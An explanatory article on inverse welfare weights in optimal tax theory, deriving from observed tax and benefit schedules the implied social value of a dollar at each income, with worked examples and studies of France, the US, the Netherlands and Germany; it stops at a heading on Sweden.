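# Inverse Welfare Weights: What a Policy Implies About Whose Gains Count

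## What welfare weights are and how a policy can imply them

Inverse welfare weights are the values that a policymaker would have to place on an extra dollar for each person for an observed policy to be the best available. Economists developed the idea for taxes. A government that taxes high earners to pay benefits to low earners has to choose how much to redistribute. If it chose that amount because both more and less redistribution looked worse, economists can work backwards from the choice to how much it valued an extra dollar for each group. The method belongs to the theory of optimal taxation, a branch of welfare economics that studies which taxes best serve a stated social goal.

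### Weights on money and weights on utility

A social welfare function is a rule that combines everyone's well-being into one measure for policy to maximise. The usual version is a weighted sum:

W = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ωₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i (their well-being, expressed as a number) and ωᵢ is that person's utility weight. Equal utility weights give the utilitarian rule, which adds up well-being. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known defence of the weighted sum. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024), he showed in 1955 that weighted sums are the only social rankings that respect unanimous agreement, provided that individuals and society both judge risky prospects by their expected utility, but his theorem does not determine what the weights should be.

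Taxes and benefits move money, though, and nobody observes utility directly. Applied work therefore uses a different number, the welfare weight g, which is the social value of one extra dollar for a given person relative to a dollar of public funds. The two weights are linked:

gᵢ = ωᵢ × (marginal utility of income of person i) / λ

Marginal utility is the extra well-being that one more dollar brings, and λ is the social value of a dollar in the treasury.

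Welfare weights, which apply to money, can differ greatly from weights on utility. Suppose that marginal utility is inversely proportional to income, a common textbook assumption. An extra dollar then adds four times as much utility for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $80,000. A utilitarian, who gives both people the same utility weight, therefore gives the poorer one four times the welfare weight. Someone who adds up dollars without regard to who gets them gives both people the same welfare weight, and so implicitly counts the richer person's well-being four times as heavily. An inversion recovers the weights on money. Deriving weights on utility from them requires a further assumption about marginal utility, which can't be inferred from the policy.

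### The ordinary problem and the inverse one

In the ordinary problem, an economist picks a social welfare function, describes how people respond to taxes, and computes the best policy. James Mirrlees established this approach for income taxes in 1971, assuming the government can observe people's earnings but not their ability or effort. In the inverse problem, the economist takes the policy as given and solves for the welfare weights. Hendren's lecture slides *Redistributive Concerns* (2020) show the two problems as arrows, one from social preferences to taxes and the other from taxes to social preferences.

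Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, point out that the optimal tax schedule depends heavily on which social welfare function the economist chooses. A Rawlsian function, which counts only the worst-off person, leads to very high marginal tax rates on people with low earning ability. (The marginal tax rate is the share of one extra dollar of earnings that goes in taxes and withdrawn benefits.) A utilitarian function leads to something closer to a flat rate. An economist who finds that a country's tax schedule differs from the computed optimum therefore learns little, because another function might have fitted. The inverse problem is to find the weights that would fit the actual schedule, so that people can debate whether those weights are reasonable. Bourguignon and Spadaro check in particular whether the weights are positive for everyone and fall as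 people get better off.

### The small-reform argument

The link from a policy to its weights rests on a simple property of any best choice: no small change to it can be an improvement. Consider two groups, A and B, and let c stand for what it costs the government's budget to make a group's members one dollar better off. Now suppose that the government withdraws one budget dollar from group B and spends it on group A. Total spending does not change. Group A gains benefits worth 1/c_A dollars and group B loses benefits worth 1/c_B dollars, so weighted welfare changes by

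g_A / c_A − g_B / c_B

If this number is positive, the government should make the switch, and if it is negative, it should switch from A to B instead. The original policy can be optimal only if the number is zero, that is, if the ratio g/c is the same for both groups. The argument extends to any number of groups, and Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, makes it for every level of income. For a policy to be optimal, each group's welfare weight must be proportional to what it costs the government to make that group one dollar better off.

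So the whole exercise comes down to measuring costs. A dollar of benefit does not usually cost the budget exactly one dollar, because people change what they do in response. Some work less, some take a job in order to qualify, and others report more income because they now keep more of it. Each of these changes alters the tax that the government collects or the benefits that it pays. Economists call this effect on the budget the fiscal externality, FE, and with FE counted as an addition to cost,

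c = 1 + FE

The "1" is the dollar the government gives out, and FE can be positive or negative. Hendren estimates that in the United States, giving low earners one more dollar through the earned income tax credit, a wage subsidy paid through the tax system, costs the government about $1.15, because recipients adjust their earnings to get more of the credit. He estimates that a dollar of tax cuts for high earners costs about $0.65, because lower rates raise the income they report and the government taxes the increase.

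These responses count in the cost but not in the benefit, even though a person who works less gains some free time. The justification is the envelope theorem, which applies to people who are already choosing what is best for them. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and keeps $20 after tax. The worker adds hours until the last one is barely worth it, so an hour of leisure must also be worth about $20. If a new benefit leads the worker to drop one hour, the worker gives up $20 of take-home pay for leisure worth about $20. That switch leaves the worker about as well off, but the government collects $10 less in tax.

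Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, give the general proof in a footnote. When a small reform changes a person's tax by dT and the person responds by changing earnings by dz, utility changes by

du = −u_c · dT + [u_c · (1 − T′) + u_z] · dz

where T′ is the marginal tax rate, u_c is the gain in utility from a dollar more to spend, and u_z is the (negative) effect on utility of the effort needed to earn a dollar more. The square bracket compares the reward for earning another dollar with the effort. People who have chosen their earnings well have already driven it to zero, and only the first term is left. To first order, then, a one-dollar tax cut is worth one dollar to the person who gets it, whatever that person does next. "To first order" means that the neglected part shrinks faster than the reform does: halve the reform and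 the error falls to about a quarter. For large reforms the shortcut can fail.

The argument makes no assumption about where the weights come from. Saez and Stantcheva therefore drop the social welfare function and start from the weights themselves, which they allow to depend on things such as taxes paid or family background. If society favours people from disadvantaged backgrounds, and such people are rarer at high incomes, the average weight falls with income for reasons unrelated to marginal utility. They also prove that for any optimum reached this way with nonnegative weights, some set of utility weights satisfies the same condition. A single observed policy therefore cannot show whether a government maximises a sum of utilities or follows another idea of fairness.

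Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, objects that weights without a utilitarian structure lead to cycles, in which one tax policy ranks above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. An inversion at a single policy does not produce such a cycle, because it compares that policy only with slight variations on it. The problem arises when someone applies the principle behind the weights to other policies. Sher thinks this is hard to avoid, because anyone dissatisfied with the current policy will want to compare alternatives.

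### A two-group example

Suppose that groups A and B are equal in size, and that a dollar of benefit costs the government $1.20 for group A and $0.80 for group B. Taking a dollar of benefit from a member of B saves 80 cents, which is enough to give a member of A about 67 cents (0.80/1.20). Taking a dollar of benefit from a member of A saves $1.20, which is enough to give a member of B $1.50 (1.20/0.80).

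A government that leaves the policy alone must regard these trades as not worth making. If it valued A's dollar twice as highly as B's, it would gain from moving money to A, since 67 cents counted double is more than a dollar. If it valued the two equally, it would gain from moving money to B, since each dollar taken from A becomes $1.50. It gains from neither trade only if A's dollar counts 1.5 times as much as B's, so the implied welfare weights are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

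The policy determines only the ratio of the weights. Weights of 3 and 2, or of 12 and 8, would lead to the same decisions, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which reforms raise weighted welfare. Economists usually scale the weights so that they average one across the population. The pair 1.2 and 0.8 already does. If group A made up only a quarter of the population, the average would be 0.9, and dividing by it would give weights of about 1.33 and 0.89, which still have a ratio of 1.5.

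The textbook chapter *Redistributive Taxation* derives the average weight of one from a payment of the same amount to everybody. If the payment does not change how much people work, giving each person a dollar costs the treasury one dollar per person, so at an optimum a dollar of public funds must be worth the same as a dollar spread evenly over the population. A weight above one then means that a dollar to that group counts for more than a dollar in the treasury. If the payment does change how much people work, the raw costs need not average one, and Hendren's slides divide each of them by their mean.

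The example also shows how much the two kinds of weight can differ. Suppose everyone in A has an income of $20,000, everyone in B has $80,000, and marginal utility is again inversely proportional to income. An extra dollar then adds four times as much well-being in A as in B, so the ratio of utility weights is 1.5 divided by 4, or 0.375. The policy therefore gives more weight to a dollar for the poorer group than to a dollar for the richer group, but less weight to the same gain in well-being.

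### What every inversion needs

To infer welfare weights from an observed policy, we need to know what else the policymaker could have chosen. These alternatives limit which weights we can infer. An income tax treats people with the same income alike, apart from differences such as family circumstances, so it reveals only the average weight at each income. We can't infer from it whether the government cares more about the sick than about healthy people with the same income. To infer an exact weight, we also need the policymaker to have been able to move the policy in either direction. A government that has raised a benefit to a legal ceiling might have wanted to raise it further, so its choice gives only a lower limit on the recipients' relative weight.

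The analyst must also know who actually gains. In an illustration by Hendren, employers respond to a one-dollar tax cut by lowering wages by 50 cents, so the worker gains only 50 cents. Hendren's own calculation, like most of this literature, assumes that tax changes do not affect wages. Saez and Stantcheva note that the envelope theorem does not cover cases where one person's choices directly affect others, or where the government thinks that people choose badly for themselves.

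The remaining ingredient, how behaviour responds, tends to be the weakest, and two analysts who disagree about it will infer different weights from the same policy. If the responses in the two-group example were half as large and the policy stayed the same, the costs would be $1.10 and $0.90, and A's relative weight would drop from 1.5 to 1.22. With no responses, both costs would be one dollar and the weights would be equal, however unequal the two groups' incomes. This is because a government that could redistribute at no cost, and chose not to, would have shown that it valued a dollar equally in either group's hands.

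The implied weights also depend on treating the policy as optimal. The costs of $1.20 and $0.80 are facts about the budget. They reflect a policymaker's values only if the policymaker knew them and did not want to make any of the available small changes. The calculation tests that assumption only in the extreme case where no set of non-negative weights fits the policy. Ahmad and Stern (1984), in *The Theory of Reform and Indian Indirect Taxes*, showed that some reform would then be a Pareto improvement, making at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Otherwise, some set of weights will fit, even if the policy came about by accident.

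### Origins

Bourguignon and Spadaro cite a 1968 work by Kurz for the general idea of an "optimum inverse" method, but the method was first applied to distribution in Norway. Vidar Christiansen wrote a memorandum at the University of Oslo in 1977 on deriving distributive weights for cost-benefit analysis, and a year later Christiansen and Jansen (1978), in *Implicit Social Preferences in the Norwegian System of Indirect Taxation*, estimated the weights implicit in Norway's taxes on goods. Ahmad and Stern defined the "inverse optimum problem" in their work on India. Bourguignon and Spadaro then applied the method to the income tax, using Mirrlees's model and French data, and believed they were the first to do so. Many more studies soon followed. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) compared 17 EU countries with the United States, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman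 inverted the tax plans of Dutch political parties, and Hendren used every US income tax return for 2012. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) extends the method beyond taxes to algorithms that sort people into classes, to find the welfare weights that would support their decisions.

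## Recovering weights from an income tax schedule

The two-group argument also applies to an income tax, where each level of income is a group with its own welfare weight. But a government can't give a dollar to people who earn $50,000 without tempting people who earn slightly more or less to change their earnings and collect it too. The standard derivation therefore starts with a rise in the marginal tax rate on one narrow band of income. The simplest version assumes that everyone keeps working and that becoming a little richer or poorer does not in itself change what people earn.

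### Raising the rate in one narrow band

Diamond and Saez (2011), in *Derivations of Optimal Tax Formulas*, suppose the government raises the marginal tax rate by a small amount dτ on income between y and y + dy and leaves every other rate unchanged. T′ is the marginal tax rate at y. F(y) is the share of people who earn no more than y, and f(y) is the density of earners at y, so a share f(y)·dy of the population earns an income in this band. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage rise in reported income when people keep one percent more of an extra dollar.

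Everyone above the band now pays the higher rate on the whole band, which costs each of them dτ·dy. Their own marginal rate is the same as before, so they go on earning what they earned. The government gains

dτ · dy · (1 − F(y))

The people who pay this are worse off by the same amount. If their average welfare weight is G(y), weighted welfare falls by

dτ · dy · (1 − F(y)) · G(y)

People inside the band respond, because they keep less of an extra dollar. Each of them cuts income by e·y·dτ/(1 − T′), and the government loses a share T′ of that. Revenue therefore falls by

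dτ · dy · e · y · f(y) · T′/(1 − T′)

(People inside the band also pay slightly more tax, but they are so few, and the extra tax is so small, that this drops out when the band is narrow.)

If the tax schedule is optimal, the gain must equal the two losses together. Dividing by dτ·dy and rearranging gives the Diamond–Saez condition:

T′/(1 − T′) = (1/e) · (1 − G(y)) · (1 − F(y)) / (y·f(y))

Saez (2001), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, derived a more general version and pointed out that it could be used for the inverse problem. The first step is to solve for G:

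G(y) = 1 − e · T′/(1 − T′) · y·f(y)/(1 − F(y))

Suppose that 100,000 people earn more than $101,000 and 2,000 people earn between $100,000 and $101,000. The marginal rate is 40% and the elasticity is 0.3. The government raises the rate in the band by a tenth of a percentage point, so each person above it pays $1 more, or $100,000 in all. People in the band used to keep 60 cents of an extra dollar and now keep 59.9 cents, a sixth of one percent less. They cut their incomes by 0.3 times that percentage, or about $50 each. The government loses $20 of tax on each of them, or $40,000 in total. Taking $100,000 from people above the band has therefore raised only $60,000. If the government sees no point in moving the rate up or down, it must value a dollar held by people above the band at 60 cents of public money, so G is 0.6.

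### From averages to the weight at each income

G(y) is an average over everyone who earns more than y. To get the weight at y itself, let R(y) stand for e·y·f(y)·T′/(1 − T′), which is the revenue that the government loses through lower earnings at y when it takes one dollar from everybody above y. In the example R is $40,000. The total weight of the people above y is then

(1 − F(y)) · G(y) = 1 − F(y) − R(y)

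Moving y up slightly removes the people at y from this total, so the rate at which the total falls gives their weight. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, therefore differentiate it:

g(y) = −(1/f(y)) · d/dy [1 − F(y) − R(y)]

The derivative of 1 − F(y) is −f(y), which leaves

g(y) = 1 + R′(y)/f(y)

This equals one plus the fiscal externality of a tax cut aimed at income y. To give a dollar only to people who earn between y and y + w, the government has to lower the marginal rate just below y until the tax bill at y is a dollar smaller, then raise the rate just above y + w until the tax cut is gone. People at the lower edge earn more because they keep more of each extra dollar they earn, and the government gains R(y). People at the upper edge earn less, and the government loses R(y + w). The difference, R(y + w) − R(y), is the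 extra cost of giving a dollar to each of the f(y)·w people in the band. As the band narrows, the extra cost per recipient approaches R′(y)/f(y).

*Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren 2014) starts from this targeted tax cut and, under the same assumptions, gets the same number as Lockwood and Weinzierl. R is zero at an income of zero and approaches zero at the very top, so the extra costs cancel out across the population and the weights average one without rescaling.

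### A short formula

If the marginal rate and the elasticity are constant around y, R changes with income only because y·f(y) does. This product measures how many people there are in a band of a given percentage width, say from y to 1% above y. The local Pareto parameter, α, is the percentage by which that number falls when income rises by one percent:

α = −(1 + y·f′(y)/f(y))

Writing t for the constant rate, the weight becomes

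g = 1 − e · α · t/(1 − t)

These examples use an elasticity of 0.3. At low incomes the density is often nearly flat, with about as many people in one thousand-dollar band as in the next, so α is −1. With a marginal rate of 20%, g is 1 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 1.08. A dollar of tax cut costs more than a dollar because the people just above the target income, who earn less to get the cut, outnumber the people just below it, who earn more. When α is 0, the two groups balance, and g is 1 whatever the elasticity and the tax rate. When α is 1.5 and the marginal rate is 40%, g is 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.667, or 0.70. Most of the people who respond are then below the target, and the tax on their extra earnings pays for part of the cut.

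In US tax returns for 2012, Hendren finds that α rises from about −1 at the bottom of the income distribution to between 1.5 and 2 at the top. It crosses zero near the 60th percentile, at an income of about $43,000. As long as the elasticity and the marginal tax rates are positive, the sign of α determines whether each weight is above or below one, regardless of the elasticity's size.

The short formula can be inaccurate where marginal rates change with income. If rates are rising, people who lower their incomes to benefit from the tax cut were paying a higher marginal rate than those who raise theirs, so the cut costs more than the formula implies. For example, if the marginal rate is 30% and rises by 0.3 percentage points for each 1% increase in income, with α at 0.5 and e at 0.3, the short formula gives a weight of 0.94, while the full formula, which includes the slope of the tax rate,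 gives 1.12.

### The top bracket and the choice of elasticity

The short formula works best in the top bracket, where the rate is constant by law. The upper end of the income distribution is also close to a Pareto distribution, for which α is the same at every income. When the rate and α are both constant, the average weight above y equals the weight at y.

Lockwood and Weinzierl quote a calculation that Diamond and Saez made for the United States. The top marginal rate was 42.5%, counting federal, Medicare and state taxes. With α at 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25,

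g = 1 − 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.425/0.575 = 0.72

So the 42.5 percent rate was optimal only for a government that valued a dollar for the highest earners at 72 cents of public money. Conventional assumptions imply a much lower weight. If utility is logarithmic in consumption and everyone's utility counts equally, a dollar for the average family in the top 1 percent in 2007 was worth only 3.9 percent as much as a dollar for the median family. A 42.5 percent rate would imply a top weight of zero only if the elasticity were about 0.9.

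The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, and for a top rate of 60%, with α still at 1.5.

| Elasticity | Top weight if the rate is 42.5% | Top weight if the rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | −1.03 |

Raising the elasticity by 0.1 lowers the weight by about 0.11 at the lower rate and by more than 0.22 at the higher rate, because t/(1 − t) grows quickly as t rises. The weight is zero at the revenue-maximising rate, 1/(1 + α·e), and negative above it.

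In a 2012 survey cited by Lockwood and Weinzierl, Saez, Slemrod and Giertz put the best available estimates of the long-run elasticity between 0.12 and 0.40, but called none of them truly convincing. In the 42.5% example, raising the elasticity from 0.12 to 0.40 lowers the top weight from 0.87 to 0.56. Larger estimates for high earners appeared in the 1990s, but researchers later attributed them to responses that do not belong in a long-run elasticity, so using them would make the inferred top weight too low. Even a high elasticity does not always bring the top weight down to its conventional level. In Lockwood and Weinzierl's inversion of the 2010 US schedule, the top weight is still above 0.4 at an elasticity of 0.6.

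An analyst cannot recover welfare weights from the tax schedule alone, because the top rate depends on both the weight the government gives top earners and how strongly it thinks they respond to taxes (the elasticity). A top rate of 42.5% is consistent with a government that values top earners' dollars almost as much as anyone's and thinks they respond very little, or with one that ignores their welfare and thinks they respond a great deal. To tell these apart, the analyst needs to know what elasticity the government assumed.

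If the elasticity is the same for everyone, an error in it scales every weight's distance from one by the same factor, so the ranking of incomes by weight stays the same. Doubling the elasticity, for example, doubles each distance. The ranking can change if elasticities differ by income. Hendren uses 0.31 for workers whose earned income tax credit grows with their earnings, 0.14 for those whose credit is shrinking, and 0.3 for everyone else. The formula for g(y) allows for such differences, but any change in the elasticity between incomes then affects R′, and therefore the weights.

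### The income distribution and the tax rates

Tax returns and surveys supply the income distribution. Analysts can measure its shape near the top by dividing the average income of people above some threshold by the threshold itself. In a Pareto distribution this ratio equals α/(α − 1) at every threshold. Saez found that for US wages in 1992 and 1993 the ratio stayed close to 2 from $150,000 up to $30 million, which implies an α of 2. Using an α of 2 instead of 1.5 in the top-bracket example would lower the weight from 0.72 to 0.63. An analyst who thinks the top tail is thinner than it is will therefore underestimate the weight the government places on top earners.

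The definition of income matters as well. Lockwood and Weinzierl leave out capital gains, which the United States mostly taxes separately, and report that including them does not change their basic results. They also use official Congressional Budget Office figures instead of more detailed tax records, partly because policymakers had seen the official figures. That choice makes sense if the purpose is to learn what policymakers intended.

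The tax rate has to be the effective marginal rate, which counts every tax and every withdrawn benefit. Leaving any of these out pushes the implied weight towards one. Counting only the 35% federal income tax, for example, would give a top-bracket weight of 0.80. Consumption taxes count too, because people earn money to spend it. Bourguignon and Spadaro give the combined rate as (t + θ)/(1 + θ), where t is the income tax rate and θ is the consumption tax rate. An income tax of 40% and a consumption tax of 20% make an effective rate of 50%, which would lower the weight in the third worked point above from 0.70 to 0.55.

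Social insurance contributions are harder to classify. Bourguignon and Spadaro leave out French pension and unemployment contributions, reasoning that people get back benefits of roughly equal value. But health insurance contributions rise with earnings while the cover is much the same for everybody, so an extra euro of contributions buys the payer no extra cover. Counting health contributions as a tax raises the marginal rates by about 15 percentage points.

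Researchers rarely observe marginal rates directly. Bourguignon and Spadaro used a computer model of the French tax and benefit rules, added 5,000 francs a year to each household's gross income, and recorded how much of it the household kept. Households with the same income often faced different rates, for instance because only some qualified for housing benefit. Averaging these rates before applying the formula biases the result. If half the people at some income face a rate of 20% and half a rate of 60%, the average rate is 40%, for which t/(1 − t) is 0.67, but the average of t/(1 − t) across the two halves is 0.88. With α at 1.5 and e at 0.3, averaging the rates first gives a weight of 0.70 instead of the correct 0.61. Hendren avoids this bias by estimating the income distribution separately for each tax schedule that people face.

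Very high marginal rates cause the most trouble because t/(1 − t) rises from 1 at t = 50% to 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%, and is infinite at 100%. Under France's minimum-income scheme, recipients who took a job lost benefits equal to half of their extra earnings during a transition period, and equal to all of their extra earnings afterwards. Bourguignon and Spadaro used 75%, the midpoint between these two rates. This is a reasonable compromise, but the implied weights for the poorest workers depend heavily on it.

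### Working out abilities first

Bourguignon and Spadaro reach the weights by a longer route, which stays closer to Mirrlees's original model. In that model people differ in ability, w, which means how much they produce in an hour. They choose how much labour to supply, L, and earn w·L. Bourguignon and Spadaro pick a utility function for which labour supply has a constant elasticity ε and does not depend on how rich a person is:

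L = k · w^ε · (1 − t)^ε

where k is a constant. Multiplying both sides by w turns this into an equation for earnings Y, and solving it for w gives

w = (Y/k)^(1/(1+ε)) · (1 − t)^(−ε/(1+ε))

For any assumed elasticity, a household's earnings and marginal tax rate thus determine its ability. Suppose the elasticity ε is 0.5 and two people both earn $60,000, one at a marginal rate of 20 percent and the other at 50 percent. The second must be about 17 percent more able, because they earn the same despite a weaker incentive. If two people face the same rate and one earns twice as much, the higher earner is 59 percent more able. With an elasticity of 0.1, the gap would be 88 percent, since differences in effort would then explain less of the difference in earnings.

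Bourguignon and Spadaro then estimate how many people there are at each level of ability. If H(w) is the share of people with ability no higher than w, and h(w) is the density, the average weight on people above w is

S(w) = 1 − t/(1 − t) · ε/(1 + ε) · w·h(w)/(1 − H(w))

This looks like the formula for G(y), apart from the factor 1/(1 + ε), which is there because ability is more equally distributed than income. If the top of the income distribution has a Pareto parameter of 1.5 and ε is 0.5, the parameter for ability is 1.5 × (1 + 0.5), or 2.25. Dividing by 1 + ε brings it back to 1.5, so the two formulas agree.

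Bourguignon and Spadaro tried using hourly wages to measure ability for single workers. But wages don't reflect differences in effort, and it is unclear how to combine two earners' wages into one figure for a household. Inferring ability from income avoids both problems but relies on the assumed utility function. Saez doubts that anyone could measure this kind of ability and treats it as a calculating device.

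The device is necessary for working out the effects of a tax schedule that is not in force, because incomes would change under the new schedule but abilities would not. An economist computing the best possible tax always faces this problem. Inverting an existing tax avoids it, because the observed incomes already reflect that tax.

The Dutch party programmes are an intermediate case, since the parties proposed taxes that did not yet exist. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, therefore built a full model with abilities. They also tried the simpler formula, with the income distribution and elasticities held at their existing values, and found that it approximated the model's weights extremely well. It probably helped that the parties' plans were all close to the existing system.

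### When being poorer makes people work more

So far, we have assumed that people above the band pay the extra tax without changing what they earn. In reality, they may work more to make up for the lost income, which economists call an income effect. Suppose each of the 100,000 people above the band in the earlier example earns 10 cents more in response to the extra dollar of tax. At a tax rate of 40%, that brings in another $4,000, so the reform raises $64,000 and the average weight above the band rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

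With income effects there are two elasticities to keep apart. The compensated elasticity measures how people respond to a lower reward for earning when they receive enough money to be no worse off, and the uncompensated elasticity measures how they respond without that money. Saez's formula for the top tax rate contains both, and solving it for the weight gives

g = 1 − t/(1 − t) · [e_u + e_c·(α − 1)]

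where e_u is the uncompensated elasticity and e_c the compensated one. If both are 0.25, this is the earlier top-bracket example, and the weight is 0.72. If income effects lower the uncompensated elasticity to 0.10, the weight is 0.83. Lockwood and Weinzierl, who leave income effects out, note that including them would probably take their results even further from conventional assumptions.

Part of this rise disappears when the weights are rescaled to average one, because income effects make it more expensive to give money to anybody. When Hendren used an estimate of income effects based on Swedish lottery winners, the cost of a tax cut rose at every income, but the gap between the weights on low and high earners stayed the same. Jacobs and colleagues likewise found that the earnings distribution and the tax schedule largely determine the Dutch weights, and that income effects matter little.

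### Kinks and noisy weights

Real tax schedules have brackets, and the marginal rate jumps at each threshold. R jumps with it, so its slope is infinite there, and the formula assigns a spike of weight to people who earn exactly the threshold amount. Researchers have to smooth the spike, and the result depends on how widely they spread it. If the rate goes from 25% to 35% and e is 0.3, the jump adds about 1.2 to the weight of everyone in the range when it is spread over a range of incomes 5 percent wide, but only about 0.3 when the range is 20 percent wide. Neither figure is strong evidence of anyone's values, because legislators write tax schedules in brackets for practical reasons and probably never considered a smooth schedule.

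The opposite problem can arise where a benefit runs out and the marginal rate drops. If the drop is large enough, nobody who chooses as the model assumes would earn an income near that point, because they would be better off earning somewhat less or somewhat more. Bourguignon and Spadaro still found French households there, and treated their reported incomes as containing measurement error.

Even a smooth schedule needs a correction if the marginal rate varies with income. Someone who earns less because of a tax rise slides down to a lower marginal rate, and this dampens the response. Saez deals with it by replacing the actual density of earners with a "virtual" one, the density that there would be if the tax schedule were a straight line around the income in question:

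f* = f · (1 − T′) / (1 − T′ + e·y·T″)

Here T″ is the slope of the marginal rate. In the earlier case of a 30% rate that rises in proportion to income, the virtual density is about 11% below the actual one. Lockwood and Weinzierl use the actual density. If people fine-tuned their earnings to the tax schedule, they would bunch at the points where the rate goes up, but most of these points in the US schedule show no pronounced bunching.

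Noise is a more general difficulty. The average weight G(y) depends on the density of earners, but the individual weight g(y) depends on the slope of that density, and estimating a slope magnifies small errors. If an analyst estimates the density at two incomes 5 percent apart, and one estimate is 2 percent too high and the other 2 percent too low, the estimate of α is off by about 0.8. With a tax rate of 40 percent and an elasticity of 0.3, this shifts g by 0.16, enough to turn a weight of 0.70 into 0.86 or 0.54. The same 2 percent error in the density moves the average weight of 0.60 in the first example by only 0.008. For this reason, Bourguignon and Spadaro base most of their conclusions on the average weight above each income rather than on the individual weights.

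Smoothing reduces the noise but adds errors of its own. Bourguignon and Spadaro average over neighbouring households, using a wider window where there are fewer of them, and in some calculations replace the thinly populated top of the distribution with a Pareto curve. Lockwood and Weinzierl had only the average incomes of eight groups, and fitted a three-parameter curve to them. The curve's slope has no noise, but the curve puts incomes somewhat too low in the middle of the distribution and too high at the very bottom. It also cannot show how the weights vary within a group, and each of the four lowest groups contains a fifth of all households. Their calculated weights approach infinity as income approaches zero, so they leave out the lowest 1 percent when averaging the weights for the poorest group.

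## Adding the decision whether to work

The formulas in the last section assume that everyone keeps working, whatever the tax schedule. This assumption does little harm at $100,000 a year, but near the bottom of the income distribution the decision whether to work is the most important response. Saez (2002), in *Optimal Income Transfer Programs*, cites studies in which the expansion of the US earned income tax credit drew many people into jobs, whereas most estimates of how much people who already work change their hours are small.

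Suppose a country pays benefits to people without jobs and withdraws them from anyone who finds one. In the hours-only model, a tax cut for low earners costs slightly more than it gives them, with a weight of 1.08 in the earlier example. But the cut also makes work more attractive to people without jobs. Each person who takes a job stops drawing benefits and may start paying tax, so the cut costs less than the hours-only model implies, and the true weight is lower.

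The hours-only model is also misleading about wage subsidies. A subsidy makes the marginal tax rate at the bottom negative, which in that model can be optimal only if the average weight on everyone further up exceeds one. Since the weights average one overall, people with no earnings must then have a below-average weight, and an analyst would conclude that the government cares little about the poorest. Saez showed that when people can choose whether to work, a subsidy can be optimal even for a government that gives non-workers the highest weight.

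### The tax on taking a job

Saez divides the population into groups. Group 0 has no job, and groups 1, 2, 3 and so on hold jobs with rising pay. A member of group i pays net tax T_i (negative when benefits exceed taxes) and has disposable income c_i, and the group makes up a share h_i of the population. In the simplest version, each person is suited to one kind of job and chooses between that job and none, so the choice depends only on the gain from working, c_i − c_0. The participation elasticity η_i is the percentage rise in the number of people in group i when this gain rises by one percent.

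Now the government gives one more dollar to everyone in group i. This costs h_i dollars directly. It also raises the gain from working, and the group grows by η_i·h_i/(c_i − c_0). Each newcomer improves the budget by T_i − T_0, the tax on the job plus the benefit that the government no longer pays. The newcomers were almost indifferent between working and not working, so by the envelope theorem their own gain is negligible. Dividing the net cost by h_i gives the welfare weight:

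g_i = 1 − η_i · (T_i − T_0)/(c_i − c_0)

Suppose a job pays $20,000, and someone who takes it pays $2,000 in tax and loses $8,000 in benefits. They give up $10,000 and gain $10,000, so the fraction is one, and with an elasticity of 0.5 the weight is 0.5. To check this, suppose 100,000 people hold such jobs and each gets a $100 tax cut, at a direct cost of $10 million. The gain from working rises by 1 percent, so 500 more people take jobs. Each of them saves the government $10,000, for a total of $5 million, which recovers half the direct cost of the tax cut.

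The weight falls quickly as people lose more of their pay. If they lose 80 percent of it to taxes and lost benefits, the fraction is 4, and even an elasticity of 0.25 brings the weight to zero.

An in-work subsidy raises the weight. If the government in the example replaces the $2,000 tax with a $4,000 subsidy, a new worker's government support falls by only $4,000, and working raises their income by $16,000. With the same elasticity, the weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. The weight exceeds one only if the government pays people more when they work than when they don't. Suppose non-workers get $2,000, while someone who earns $8,000 gets a subsidy of $4,000. Each new worker then costs the government an extra $2,000 and gains $10,000, so the weight is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 1.1. The government would choose this subsidy only if it valued a dollar for these workers at $1.10 of public money.

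### Several moves at once

In Saez's full model people can also move between neighbouring groups, for instance by working more hours or taking a better-paid job. The elasticity ζ_i measures how strongly the size of group i responds to the gap in disposable income between it and the group below. The weight becomes

g_i = 1 − η_i·(T_i − T_0)/(c_i − c_0) − ζ_i·(T_i − T_{i−1})/(c_i − c_{i−1}) + ζ_{i+1}·(T_{i+1} − T_i)/(c_{i+1} − c_i)·(h_{i+1}/h_i)

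Giving a dollar to group i draws in people who had no job, people who earned less and people who earned more. The first two normally increase government revenue when they join, which lowers the group's weight. People who earned more reduce it, which raises the weight.

*Normative Judgments Implicit in the Tax System* (Isaak and Jessen, 2024) applies this formula to German data for 2019. It sorts childless single people in work into nine groups of equal size. The second-lowest group earned an average of €14,141 a year. Compared with having no job, its members gave up €9,023 in taxes and benefits and gained €5,009. With a participation elasticity of 0.33, people entering work lower the weight by 0.59. People moving up from the group below lower it by another 0.35, and people moving down from the group above raise it by 0.21. That leaves 0.26 (the published figure is 0.25, because the elasticities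 here are rounded). On this calculation, Germany's taxes and benefits are optimal only if a euro for these workers is worth about a quarter as much as a euro in the treasury.

The weight on non-workers (group 0) comes from a different step. Saez's benchmark has no income effects, so the weights average one, and the weight on non-workers follows from that average and the workers' weights. If workers' weights average 0.8 and 20 percent of people have no job, non-workers get a weight of 1.8. If only 5 percent have no job, they get 4.8. The weight on non-workers can therefore differ greatly between countries where workers' weights have similar averages.

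### Sweden from 1971 to 2012

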